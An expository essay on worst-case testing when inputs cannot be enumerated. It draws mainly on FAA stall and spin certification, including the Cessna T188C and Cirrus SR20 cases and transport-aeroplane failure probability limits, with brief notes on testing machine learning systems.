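# Worst-case testing of systems whose input space cannot be enumerated

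## What a worst-case test has to establish

A worst-case test checks a system under the most adverse condition in a stated set, so that a pass can count for every other condition in the set. Suppose an aircraft is stable with its load as far aft as permitted, and moving the load forward can only make it more stable. One flight with the load at the aft limit then shows that the aircraft is stable at every permitted loading. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and power grids rely on this kind of reasoning because nobody can test every condition these systems will meet.

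A system's *input space* is everything it can receive or undergo, including its operators' actions and the state of its surroundings. A *test condition* is one fully specified point in that space, such as a particular combination of loading, speed, power setting and control movement. Engineers can describe much of an aircraft's input space with a modest number of quantities, each with a lower and an upper limit. They cannot do this for many machine learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A chatbot that accepts any text and a car that drives itself through any street have *open-ended inputs*, meaning that there is no agreed list of the factors that matter or of their ranges. Researchers do not yet know how far worst-case testing can work for such systems, or what could replace it where it fails.

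### The average and the worst

Most testing of machine learning systems measures an average. Write $X$ for the set of conditions and $\ell(x)$ for the loss at condition $x$, which is 0 if the system behaves acceptably there and 1 if it fails. Let $D$ be the distribution of conditions that arise in use, so that common conditions carry more weight than rare ones. The average failure rate is an expectation,

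$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell(x)],$$

and the worst case is the largest loss anywhere in the set,

$$R_{\text{max}} = \max_{x \in X} \ell(x).$$

(If the losses are graded and the set is infinite, the maximum becomes a supremum, the lowest ceiling that no loss exceeds.)

A system that fails in exactly one of a million equally likely conditions has an average failure rate of 0.000001, but its failure rate in the worst condition is 1, the same as that of a system that always fails. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) draws the same contrast for pass/fail scoring, where a maximum loss below 1 means that every example in the set is right, but an average loss below 1 means only that at least one is.

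Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a sample from $D$ is enough to estimate the expectation, but computing the maximum directly requires searching the whole input space, and the computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Random sampling is a poor way to search because it reaches each condition only about as often as users do. A failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten thousand random trials.

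In medical question answering, the average error rate can be far below the worst-case rate. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared 34 language models and found a mean high-risk error rate of 12.0% per question, which fell to 2.6% when the models received clean evidence. But more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and 33 of the 34 did on the worst one. Several questions had high-risk error rates above 60% even when averaged over six ways of running the models. These were only the worst of the questions tested, and a clinician may ask a worse one.

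An average is a sensible measure when failures are frequent, small and independent, as with a spam filter, but the worst case matters when a single failure is intolerable. Because $R_{\text{max}}$ does not account for likelihood, the result depends heavily on what $X$ includes. If $X$ includes a mid-air collision that tears off a wing, every aircraft fails the test.

### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

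The claim that a worst-case test has to support is universal: for every $x$ in $X$, the loss is 0. One failed test refutes it. One passed test confirms it at one point and, taken alone, leaves all the other points as they were. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra drew the well-known conclusion: testing can show that bugs are present, never that they are absent (Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*). For machine learning, Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, put the point in terms of bounds. A tester who finds $n$ inputs that cause failure knows that at least $n$ exist, while a guarantee requires knowing that at most $n$ do. In the notation above, if $T$ is the set of conditions that the testers tried, then

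$$\max_{t \in T} \ell(t) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} \ell(x).$$

Testers measure the left side, and the claim concerns the right side. Something other than the tests has to close the gap.

Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, gives that something a place in the formalism. A test set, he argues, means nothing without two companions: a set of hypotheses $H$ about the program, and a procedure $O$ that judges each test. What the tester wants is

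$$H + \text{success of } T \text{ via } O \iff \text{correctness}.$$

The stronger the tester's hypotheses about the program, the smaller the test set $T$ can be. A tester who assumes almost nothing has to include every case in $T$, while one who assumes that the program is correct can leave $T$ empty. Practical testing lies somewhere between. But a hypothesis can be false, and if a faulty program passes all its tests, at least one hypothesis was false. In the aircraft example, the hypothesis is that a load further forward can only add stability. Without that hypothesis, the flight with the aft load is evidence only about the aft load.

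*Toward a theory of test data selection* proves that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, which appears to contradict Dijkstra's claim that testing can never do this. The two are compatible because the theorem is useful only to a tester who can show that the tests are reliable, and showing this takes knowledge of the program that the test results do not provide.

Some systems can pass a test and then fail when the same test is repeated. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one try and give a harmful answer on the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put each of a set of harmful requests to five safety-trained models 10,000 times. Every model gave a harmful answer at least once to far more of the requests than a single try had suggested.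 For such a system, $\ell(x)$ is a probability of failure, and when it is small, one trial gives little information about it.

### The four steps of a test programme

The designers of a worst-case test programme define the set of conditions, find the critical ones, judge the outcome under each, and then use the results to infer what would happen under the conditions they did not test.

The US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes contain all four. Under *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an applicant for certification names a range of loading conditions and must meet each flight requirement at every appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity within that range. During a test flight, the quantities critical for that test, such as weight, loading, airspeed, power and wind, must stay within acceptable tolerances of their critical values.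 Each flight requirement sets the standard for passing, for instance that the pilot can recover the aircraft from a stall. The applicant may use calculations as well as flight tests, provided that the calculations are based on test results and are equally accurate. The applicant must also systematically investigate each probable combination that was not flown, unless existing results support a reasonable inference about it.

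The set $X$ is partly a matter of choice. eCFR's *§ 25.27 Center of gravity limits* forbids any loading limit beyond the extremes at which the applicant has shown compliance. An aircraft that performs badly with a far-aft load can therefore still gain approval if the applicant sets the limit further forward, shrinking $X$ until the universal claim is true. This is legitimate, but it protects passengers only if the operator keeps every load inside the limit.

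Each step relies on the one before, because testers must fix a set before they can look for its critical members. The sections below follow the steps first through aviation, where each has a settled form, and then through machine learning, where fixing the set is already difficult.

### Three meanings of "cannot be enumerated"

Three switches, each on or off, have $2^3 = 8$ settings. A tester can try all eight in a minute and doesn't have to infer anything about untested settings. An input space is *enumerable in practice* if it is small enough to test completely, or regular enough that testers can try a representative of every kind of condition. When engineers say that an input space cannot be enumerated, they may mean any of three things, each with a different remedy.

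Some input spaces are finite but too large to enumerate. Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers, which have $2^{54}$ possible combinations, or about 18 million billion. He estimated that at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, a complete test would take more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, the same test takes about seven months, but a test for 64-bit integers still takes some $10^{22}$ years. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of the software engineering profession's guide to its knowledge, treats the complete set of tests as infinite even for simple programs and has engineers choose a subset by risk and priority. Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the circuit's internal structure instead of treating it as a sealed box.

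An input space may also be impossible to enumerate because it is continuous. There are infinitely many airspeeds between 100 and 300 knots, so no amount of equipment can test them all. Yet this is often the easier case, because the range has two ends, the speeds are ordered, and an aircraft's response changes smoothly with speed over most of the range. If engineers know how much the response can change per knot, they can test a handful of speeds and bound the response at the speeds in between.

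Free text poses a different problem from Dijkstra's, although the number of possible inputs makes the two look alike. A message of 100 words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take $50{,}000^{100}$ forms, or about $10^{470}$. That is roughly the number of settings of 1,561 on-off switches, and nearly all of these messages are gibberish. Without the limit on length, the set is infinite but still enumerable in the mathematical sense, because every text has a definite place in a list that starts with all the one-word texts in alphabetical order, then all the two-word texts, and so on. Airspeeds, taken as real numbers, cannot be listed this way, yet a few flights can cover them, so the set that cannot be enumerated is the easier one to test.

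The tester of a text system has no list of inputs that anyone could finish or summarise. A range such as "100 to 300 knots" summarises a list of speeds. A comparable summary for text would name a few factors and their ranges, such that a system could be expected to treat texts with similar values in similar ways. Nobody has produced one. Texts that are next to each other in alphabetical order may have nothing in common, and inserting the word "not" can reverse what a good reply would be. Street scenes raise the same difficulty. A digital image is a finite array of numbers, so the number of possible images can be calculated exactly, but no agreed definition separates the arrays that show a street from the rest.

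Goodfellow and Papernot state that verifying a model requires defining the set of legal inputs, meaning those the model ought to handle correctly, but that no one can imagine all the natural inputs that may occur in the future. More computing power makes a large set faster to check, but it doesn't help define the set.

### Specification and oracle

A test needs both a list of inputs and a *specification*, a statement of acceptable behaviour exact enough to decide whether the system passed. Suppose the three switches are a machine's start button, the sensor on its safety guard and its emergency stop. The specification could be that the machine should run when the start button is on, the guard is closed and the emergency stop is off, and not otherwise. Of the eight settings, one should start the machine and seven should not.

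A *test oracle* is whatever determines the verdict on a test. It may be a formula, a second program, a pilot's rating or a panel of judges. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false", and the oracle needs some basis for judging this correct (years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400). For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Partial checks help. For example, a tester can require that any year reported as a leap year be divisible by 4, which catches a wrong "true" for 1901 but not for 1900.

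Listing a system's inputs and finding an oracle to judge its outputs are separate problems. Dijkstra's multiplier has far too many inputs to enumerate, but a second method of multiplication can check its output for any one of them. An examination of twenty essay questions has a complete list of inputs, but two examiners may disagree about every answer. An open-ended system often has both problems. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, observe that machine learning systems have no defined expected values to compare their outputs against. This is to be expected, since engineers tend to train a system from examples when they cannot write down the rule. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption of a single true oracle even for ordinary software, because one engineer's or user's verdict may differ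 from another's.

One response is to let a language model write the oracle or act as one. Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, just over half describe oracles that reach a verdict without a specification. Such oracles are attractive because they work where no specification exists, but a tester then has less to cite when defending a disputed verdict. The review covers models that judge other software and leaves out tests of language models themselves, for which written specifications are probably no easier to find.

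A weak oracle distorts a worst-case result more than an average. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, a measured failure rate is off by at most one percentage point, which is often tolerable. But a worst-case result is the maximum over all tests, so one false alarm in ten thousand changes a sound system's result from 0 to 1, and one missed failure can change a dangerous system's result from 1 to 0.

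## How flight tests decide whether a stall or spin is recoverable

When a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the smooth flow over its upper surface breaks up, lift falls, and the aeroplane stalls. If one wing stalls more deeply than the other, the aeroplane may roll and yaw towards that wing and keep turning by itself as it falls, which is called a spin. Pilots can normally end a stall by lowering the nose. Ending a spin takes a particular sequence of control movements, and no sequence works in some aeroplanes under some loadings.

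The *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how to test whether an aeroplane can recover from a stall or spin. Part 23 contains the US airworthiness rules for small aeroplanes. The guide is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The FAA has since replaced the rules it was written for, as described below, but the guide still gives a nearly complete worst-case test procedure, from the choice of conditions to the pass mark.

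For certification, an aeroplane has stalled when the nose drops and full nose-up control cannot stop it, when a safety device pushes the nose down, or when the pilot's control reaches its rearward stop. A pilot can see or feel each of these, so there is little room to dispute whether a stall occurred. The FAA defines a spin as sustained autorotation (turning that keeps itself going) at angles of attack above the stall. The spin is fully developed once the aeroplane is falling vertically and each turn resembles the last, which takes most aeroplanes more than one turn.

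### Stall tests

In the basic test, the pilot holds the wings level and slows down by no more than one knot per second until the aeroplane stalls. The pilot then recovers with normal use of the controls, adding power only once the aeroplane is flying again. The aeroplane fails the test if it rolls more than 15 degrees. Pilots also stall the aeroplane in turns, first slowing at the same rate and then at three to five knots per second.

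Recovery from a stall or spin must require no more than average piloting skill, and the FAA treats any need for unusually quick or anticipated control movements as unacceptable. An aeroplane therefore fails the test if the test pilot needs exceptional skill to recover it.

The test conditions are deliberately unfavourable. The aeroplane is loaded as far aft and as unevenly from side to side as the manufacturer permits. Mechanics set the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose, to its greatest permitted upward travel, so that the pilot can pull the aeroplane further into the stall. If the aeroplane is to fly at 25,000 feet or above, pilots repeat some stalls near its maximum altitude. They also vary the weight, because the worst weight differs between designs and the manufacturer has to find it for each one. An aeroplane with a powerful engine, for example,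 may behave worst when it is light.

### The spin matrix

*Spinning* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the rule that the guide was written to explain, measured recovery by the number of turns. It distinguished normal-category aeroplanes, which pilots may not spin on purpose, from acrobatic ones. The table combines the rule's limits with the guide's allowances for misused controls.

| Aeroplane | Spin before recovery | Use of controls | Turns allowed for recovery |
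|---|---|---|---|
| Normal category, single engine | One turn or three seconds, whichever is longer | Correct | 1 |
| Normal category, single engine | Up to one turn or three seconds | Misused, then correct | 2 |
| Acrobatic | Up to six turns, or more if the applicant asks | Correct | 1½ |
| Acrobatic | Up to six turns | Misused, then correct | 2 |

The one-turn test simulates a pilot who is slow to react to a stall. The FAA describes it as a check of delayed stall recovery and does not require manufacturers of normal-category aeroplanes to investigate developed spins. A pass therefore does not show whether the aeroplane would recover after four turns. The prohibition on intentional spins is meant to keep pilots from reaching that point.

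To start a spin, the pilot stalls the aeroplane, pulls the elevator control fully back and applies full rudder in the chosen direction. To stop it, the pilot closes the throttle, centres the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll), applies full opposite rudder and then moves the elevator control forward.

The guide suggests a matrix of 18 numbered cases. The first six combine three flap positions (up, approach and landing) with power off and power on, using the controls correctly. The next six repeat these combinations with the ailerons held against the spin, and the last six with the ailerons held in the direction of the spin. All 18 are spins to the left from level flight. The pilot then repeats them to the right, and again from left and right turns, which gives

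$$3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 72$$

spins if each repeat takes one flight test. The matrix also marks every case for forward, aft and off-centre loadings. Flying all of them separately at each loading would bring the total to 216.

Even this matrix leaves out combinations. The landing gear is up in a third of the cases and down in the rest, so pilots do not try each gear position with each flap setting. No case has the flaps halfway between two positions. The applicant may drop some conditions once the aeroplane's responses are known, but remains responsible for exploring every critical area.

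Because of manufacturing tolerances, two aeroplanes of the same model may differ by a degree or so in how far their control surfaces move. Testing every case at every tolerance would multiply the test matrix again, so the FAA suggests flying it first with the controls set to their nominal travel. If a condition proves critical for entry or recovery, the pilots repeat it with the controls at the worst permitted tolerance. This saves a great deal of flying, but it could miss a case that becomes critical only at the edge of the tolerance.

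### Testing "any use" of the controls

The old rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also required every spin to be recoverable after "any use" of the flight or engine controls, whether on entry or during the spin. A pilot can move the elevator, rudder, ailerons and throttle by any amount, in any order and at any speed, so test pilots cannot try every use.

The FAA uses a short list of pilot mistakes to test whether an aeroplane can recover from a spin. At a minimum, test pilots hold the ailerons with and against the spin, move the elevator before the rudder during recovery, release the elevator slowly, and vary the aeroplane's attitude on entry. For acrobatic aeroplanes, they also enter with power on and leave it on during the spin. After each mistake, the pilot applies the normal recovery and counts the turns.

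According to the guide, the aim is to induce all the *types* of control use, right or wrong, that might occur in service. Testing types instead of every possible use relies on a hypothesis in Bernot's sense: that mistakes of the same type have similar effects, and that the list of minimum checks leaves out no important type. Past accidents and tests partly support this, since the list includes errors known to be dangerous, such as leading with the elevator. But the FAA also warns that cutting power as an aeroplane rolls into a spin has produced uncontrollable spins. The list doesn't include this error, so an applicant who did only the minimum checks could miss it.

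### Approaching the worst case

Test pilots work up to the worst case because they are inside the aeroplane, although flying it first would be quicker if that case can stand for all the others. They begin with the load forward, which is usually less critical, and move it aft only after the forward tests have gone well. A load further aft shortens the distance between the centre of gravity and the tail, so the tail has less leverage to bring the nose down. If there is any doubt about recovery, pilots also test the manoeuvre in stages, recovering from a brief rotation before allowing a longer one. The FAA calls this a build-up.

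A build-up protects the pilot only if the aeroplane gives some warning as conditions worsen. One such warning is a change in the force needed to push the elevator control forward. The spin characteristics may be unsatisfactory if the force becomes excessive, and the aeroplane may be entering a deep stall if the force lightens or reverses.

Crews fly the first spins as high as is reasonably possible. Before the flight, they agree on a "hard" altitude at which everyone aboard must jump if the aeroplane is still spinning. To choose it, they estimate how many turns it will take to get out, how much height the aeroplane loses in each turn, how far they must fall to clear it and how quickly their parachutes open. Because they set the altitude in advance, nobody has to decide during the spin whether to attempt another recovery.

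The aeroplane normally also carries a spin recovery parachute. When deployed from the tail, it slows the rotation and pulls the aeroplane into a steep dive. The pilot then releases the parachute and resumes normal flight. The FAA recommends one for every aeroplane that needs spin tests, unless experience with the type shows that it is unnecessary. But the installation adds weight at the tail, which can change the spin. The final certification spins should therefore be flown without it, unless the manufacturer can show that it has no significant effect or makes the test conservative.

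### The Cessna T188C

In 1978 Cessna fitted one of its crop-spraying aeroplanes with a turbocharged engine and a new propeller to make the T188C AgHusky. Tom Wallis, the project pilot, describes the spin tests in AVweb's *A Test Pilot Spins*. He and his flight test engineer expected the heavier nose and the recovery parachute, mounted beneath and behind the tail, to make spins worse, but they found little published work to help them predict by how much.

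Wallis began at maximum weight with the load fully forward. The aeroplane did not spin readily, and every spin was recoverable, including those with misused controls and those entered from turns. With the load at the aft limit, the shorter spins to both sides also went normally. But in a one-turn spin to the left, the rotation sped up, the nose rose until he could see only sky, and the aeroplane settled into a flat spin at 90 to 120 degrees per second. Full opposite rudder and full down elevator had no effect. Moving the stick forward took 10 to 15 pounds of force, a sign that the tail had stalled. After 12 turns he deployed the recovery parachute, and the controls began to work again.

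Cessna lightened the parachute installation, reweighed the aeroplane and tried again, with the same result. This time Wallis tried ailerons in both directions, elevator before rudder, and very rapid control movements, but none of them helped. The parachute stopped the spin after 32 turns but then failed to release, because a metal ring had damaged its hook. He slowed the aeroplane enough to free the parachute and completed the recovery about 700 feet above the ground.

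Engineers then fitted strakes, small triangular surfaces ahead of the horizontal tail. At steep angles, these shed a strong swirl of air that keeps the flow attached to part of the rudder and elevator, giving the pilot some control. Wallis repeated the forward-load spins successfully, but with the load aft, the aeroplane again needed the parachute to recover from the one-turn spin to the left. An investigation found that the ground crew had loaded the aeroplane behind its aft limit. With the loading corrected, it recovered from all the normal spins.

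AVweb gives one pilot's recollection, without figures for how far behind the limit the load was. The forward tests did not help predict the aft result, and within the aft tests the result changed between a shorter spin and a full turn. Wallis blames the engine, the propeller and the parachute installation together, which means that the safety equipment contributed to the fault it was there to contain. The final failure also shows how much a pass can depend on the limit, since the modified aeroplane was recoverable with the load at its aft limit but not with the load somewhat behind it.

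Hoff (2014) reviewed the literature in *The Aeroplane Spin Motion* and concluded that no published method reliably predicts how an aeroplane will spin. He also noted that spin problems had destroyed several prototypes. Better prediction would reduce the need for flight tests.

When someone modifies an aeroplane that has already passed, it is hard to tell how much retesting it needs. The FAA acknowledges that some large modifications barely affect spin recovery, while some subtle ones change it dramatically. It has no researched criteria, so it has used rules of thumb since 1972. An increase in engine power of more than 10% or 25 horsepower, whichever is less, calls for new spin tests. If weight or rotational inertia increases by more than 10%, the applicant should consider a reduced test matrix covering the middle and edges of the envelope. An aeroplane that originally recovered in a quarter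 of a turn needs less retesting than one that took seven-eighths, because ordinary wear might push the slower one past the one-turn limit.

### When untested counts as unrecoverable

A manufacturer whose aeroplane stalls badly can sometimes install a stick pusher instead of redesigning the wing. The pusher senses an approaching stall and moves the control column forward before the wing stalls. The pilot should then encounter the bad stall only if the pusher fails. The FAA puts the aeroplane in one of two classes depending on what happens after such a failure.

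"Airplane Recoverable" covers aeroplanes that pilots have stalled with the pusher off. These aeroplanes fail to meet some requirement, for instance by rolling more than 15 degrees, but an accidental stall would be neither catastrophic nor beyond ordinary piloting skill. The pilot can therefore still recover if the pusher fails, but the applicant has to examine whether the failure creates an unsafe condition.

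"Airplane Not Recoverable" covers aeroplanes that cannot recover from a stall and those whose manufacturer chose not to investigate how the aeroplane stalls without a working stick pusher. In both cases the FAA treats pusher failure as an unsafe condition, and the aeroplane's safety depends on how rarely the pusher fails.

Putting untested aeroplanes in this class removes an incentive to skip the dangerous test. Under the FAA's classification, a manufacturer gets credit for recoverability only by demonstrating it. If the regulator instead counted a lack of recorded failures in a manufacturer's favour, the manufacturer could benefit from never flying the test. A manufacturer that considers the test too dangerous or expensive may still skip it, but then has to supply a more dependable stick pusher.

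If the stall is unsatisfactory, hazardous or unrecoverable, the pusher should act at least five knots above the speed at which the wing would stall. For aeroplanes with "known and less hazardous" stall characteristics, the margin may be as small as two knots. An applicant who has not investigated the stall can hardly claim to know its characteristics, and would presumably need the five-knot margin. Measuring either margin still requires some evidence of the speed at which the stall begins.

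A stick pusher can activate earlier or later within its tolerances, and the worst setting depends on the purpose of the test. Pilots assess stall behaviour with the latest setting, which brings the aeroplane closest to the real stall. Performance tests use the earliest setting because it raises the official stall speed, from which engineers calculate take-off and landing speeds. Designers also have to consider the pusher activating when it should not, such as just above a runway. The FAA expects this to be extremely improbable, or else harmless and recoverable.

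### The Cirrus SR20

The SR20, a four-seat aeroplane built by Cirrus Design, has a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft and its occupants to the ground. Cirrus asked the FAA to accept this parachute, together with improved stall behaviour, in place of the usual spin tests. *Equivalent of safety for Spin requirement* (2004), a file from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), contains the FAA's decision, the manufacturer's case and the European response. The JAA coordinated European certification before the European Union created its own agency, EASA.

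The FAA reviewed 1,771 stall and spin accidents in its records since 1972. Only 130, or 7%, began above the height at which aircraft circle an airport before landing. The FAA considered recovery impossible below that height, however well the aeroplane could recover in a test. After it excluded aeroplanes approved for intentional spins and accidents that involved weather, nine accidents remained in which the aeroplane might have recovered. Half of the fatal accidents in the review involved aeroplanes that had passed tests for spins of several turns. The FAA concluded that preventing spins would save more lives than making them recoverable.

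Accident records do not include spins from which pilots recovered. If the old tests made high-altitude spins survivable, such spins would rarely appear in the records, and the tests would look less useful than they were. The FAA raised this possibility but still judged the low-altitude danger to be greater. It did not accept the parachute alone, because it feared that a manufacturer relying on one might do no spin testing and leave pilots little margin before a spin began.

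Cirrus therefore had to show that, with the stick held fully back, a pilot could keep the wings within 15 degrees of level and roll the aeroplane from 15 degrees of bank on one side to 15 degrees on the other. The aeroplane also had to tolerate clumsy stalls without an uncontrollable tendency to spin. The parachute had to stop the fall within the height that similar aeroplanes lose while recovering from a one-turn spin. The test crew had to wait one turn or three seconds, whichever was longer, before deploying the parachute, to allow for a pilot's delay in recognising the spin.

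The European rules did not include the US option of showing spin resistance instead of recovery, and the JAA asked for more information about how the SR20 spun. Cirrus flew more than 60 spin entries. Its basic table contains 12:

- flaps and power off, to the left and right, at forward, middle and aft loadings;
- take-off flaps, power off, to the left and right, at the forward loading only;
- landing flaps, power off, to the left and right, at the forward loading only;
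- flaps up, power on, to the left and right, at the forward loading only.

The other entries included faster stalls, turns and ailerons held against the spin. The aeroplane stopped spinning within one turn every time, losing 1,200 to 1,800 feet.

Cirrus did not claim that the SR20 was recoverable. The company wrote that only the full matrix could support that claim and added, "It must be assumed that the SR20 has some unrecoverable characteristics." Cirrus was applying the stick-pusher presumption to a whole aeroplane. This caution was reasonable despite more than 60 successes, because most of the combinations in the table were at the forward loading, where the T188C had also passed.

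Cirrus also doubted that owners could repeat its test pilot's recoveries. To stop the spin, the pilot had to push the elevator control briskly all the way forward when the nose already seemed to point steeply down. Most private pilots had never practised any spin recovery, and those who had would have learned on aeroplanes that needed a different movement. All the tested spins were recoverable by the old standard, but Cirrus thought that a surprised private pilot probably could not recover from most of them.

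Cirrus Design therefore removed the recovery instructions from its flight manual. An SR20 handbook tells pilots only to activate the parachute in an accidental spin, and gives the minimum demonstrated height loss from a one-turn spin as 920 feet. Some owners will lose aeroplanes that a pilot could have recovered. Cirrus accepted this, arguing that more pilots would die attempting a recovery. The FAA expected some pilots to try to save the aeroplane anyway and crash, much as some military crews eject too late.

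The parachute needed tests too, though fewer. Flight International reported successful deployments at stall speed, at manoeuvring speed and one turn into a spin. None of these resembles the long flat spins of the T188C, but a pilot who follows the instruction to deploy immediately uses the parachute close to the conditions in which Cirrus tested it.

The JAA drafted a special condition that combined better stall behaviour, the parachute and an "appropriate demonstration of spins". Its file was still open in March 2004. EASA certified the SR20 on 27 May 2004, according to a data sheet from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA (2024).

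### The present rule

The FAA later made spin prevention the general requirement. Its *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* proposed replacing detailed design rules for small aeroplanes with broader performance standards, and the FAA published the final version on 30 December 2016. Under *Airworthiness Standards* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a single-engine aeroplane not certified for aerobatics "must not have a tendency to inadvertently depart controlled flight". The rule no longer requires recovery from a one-turn spin. A copy of *Stall characteristics, stall warning, and spins* in the Code of Federal Regulations, last checked in February 2026, has the same wording.

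Aerobatic aeroplanes approved for spins must still recover within one and a half turns after a spin of up to six turns. The old rule also required that no use of the controls could lead to an unrecoverable spin, but the FAA has narrowed this to any *typical* use. Tests based on a list of common mistakes come closer to supporting the narrower requirement, but someone has to decide which mistakes are typical.

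The word "tendency" is also too vague to determine whether an aircraft passes a test. Applicants have to propose a detailed method that the FAA accepts, which may be an industry standard. For example, ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Low-Speed Flight Characteristics of Aircraft* (2021) offers several ways to show that a single-engine aeroplane resists spinning.

The most demanding test is close to the old spin-resistance option. The pilot holds the stick fully back and applies full rudder for seven seconds or one complete turn, whichever comes first, and the turn must take at least four seconds. The aeroplane must then respond immediately to normal recovery controls. Pilots fly the test in both directions, first with the ailerons neutral and then with them fully opposed to the turn.

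Slow aeroplanes with at most one passenger seat can instead be tested outside the envelope. The aeroplane flies 5% above its maximum weight, with its centre of gravity behind the aft limit by at least 3% of the wing's average front-to-back width. Its controls also move further than they will in service. Passing under these conditions leaves a margin for loading errors like the one that affected Wallis.

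ASTM also permits an applicant to calculate a score from a series of clumsy stalls and other low-speed manoeuvres:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of conditions resisted}}{\text{number of conditions tested}}.$$

The aeroplane must resist at least 50% of the conditions, and must either resist or recover from at least 95%. In a series of 40 conditions, it could lose control in 20, fail to recover in two of those, and still pass. This is no longer a worst-case claim, since an aeroplane can be approved despite a known failure. The applicant chooses the most adverse weight and loading by "simple analysis". This may work well for the familiar danger of an aft load, but Hoff's finding about prediction raises doubts about relying on it.

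The score then counts towards a required total of 150 points for a single-engine aeroplane with at most one passenger seat, or 200 for a larger one. Stall warnings can earn up to 100 points. The applicant can make up a shortfall with cockpit displays, controls that resist dangerous movements, or a whole-aircraft parachute. An aeroplane that misses the 50% or 95% threshold can still qualify if it reaches the required total and has a system that arrests its descent within 1,200 feet. A parachute earns more points if it needs less height. One that needs 920 feet, the figure in the SR20 handbook, would earn 10.

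## What is required when a failure cannot be recovered from

A manufacturer can gain approval for an aeroplane that cannot recover from some condition if that condition is rare enough. The manufacturer then has to show how often pilots will meet the condition, since nobody expects them to survive it. For transport aeroplanes, which include airliners and many business jets, the FAA sets a maximum probability for each level of harm and gives separate figures for a failed stick pusher.

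### Severity and probability

The FAA applies its limits to *failure conditions*, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aeroplane and the people in it, given the phase of flight and the surroundings. One broken part can produce several failure conditions. For example, the crew has time to plan a landing if an engine stops in cruise, but very little if it stops just after take-off.

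The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular from August 2024, defines four classes of harm. (A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit.)

| Class | Effect on aeroplane and passengers | Effect on pilots | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work, well within their abilities | $10^{-3}$ ("probable") |
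| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | $10^{-5}$ ("remote") |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | Too much work or distress to be relied on | $10^{-7}$ ("extremely remote") |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | Death or incapacity | $10^{-9}$ ("extremely improbable") |

Each figure is a fleet-wide average, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is expected to occur during the working lives of all aeroplanes of a type by their total flight hours. The FAA applies the limits loosely and may accept a calculated figure of up to three times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

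An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the life of the entire fleet. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aeroplanes and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A condition with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour then has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit for each failure condition comes from a target for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident in ten million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. In the imaginary fleet, 100 conditions at this limit would cause about nine accidents, although any particular condition is unlikely to cause one. The total can exceed the target if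 engineers miss a failure condition, because they have set no limit on its probability.

No test programme can include a billion flight hours, so applicants calculate these probabilities from the failure rates of parts. The FAA considers a calculation alone to be generally insufficient for a catastrophic condition, because both the data and the methods are uncertain. It also wants engineering judgement and a justification for every assumption.

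The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Designers have to assume that any one component may fail on any flight, however reliable it is. A manufacturer therefore cannot justify a valve whose failure alone would destroy the aeroplane by calculating a failure rate of $10^{-10}$. There are narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen. Otherwise, the aeroplane must be designed so that it takes at least two independent failures to kill anyone. If the manufacturer cannot show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one.

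Two exclusions from this scheme bear on systems with open-ended inputs. The first is emergency equipment in the cabin, such as escape slides and emergency lighting. The FAA could not define suitable scenarios for it because too many different things can lead to an evacuation and nobody can determine their probabilities. So even with decades of accident data, the agency has no usable distribution for this part of an airliner's input space. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

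The FAA also separates *failures*, in which a part stops working as intended, from *errors*, which include mistakes in a system's requirements or design. A failure rate describes how often parts break, so it doesn't cover software that correctly implements a mistaken requirement. For errors, the FAA relies on development assurance, a planned programme of reviews and checks meant to find and correct them before the aeroplane flies.

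### What the 2024 rule changed

The FAA began attaching numbers to these terms in 1982, but until recently the binding rule had only two levels. An older text, in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309*, required any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", and any other condition that reduced the crew's ability to cope to be "improbable". The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that took effect on 26 September 2024, splits the second group into hazardous and major conditions. It also puts the ban on catastrophic single failures in the rule itself and applies the same standard to most of the aeroplane's systems, including its engine installations.

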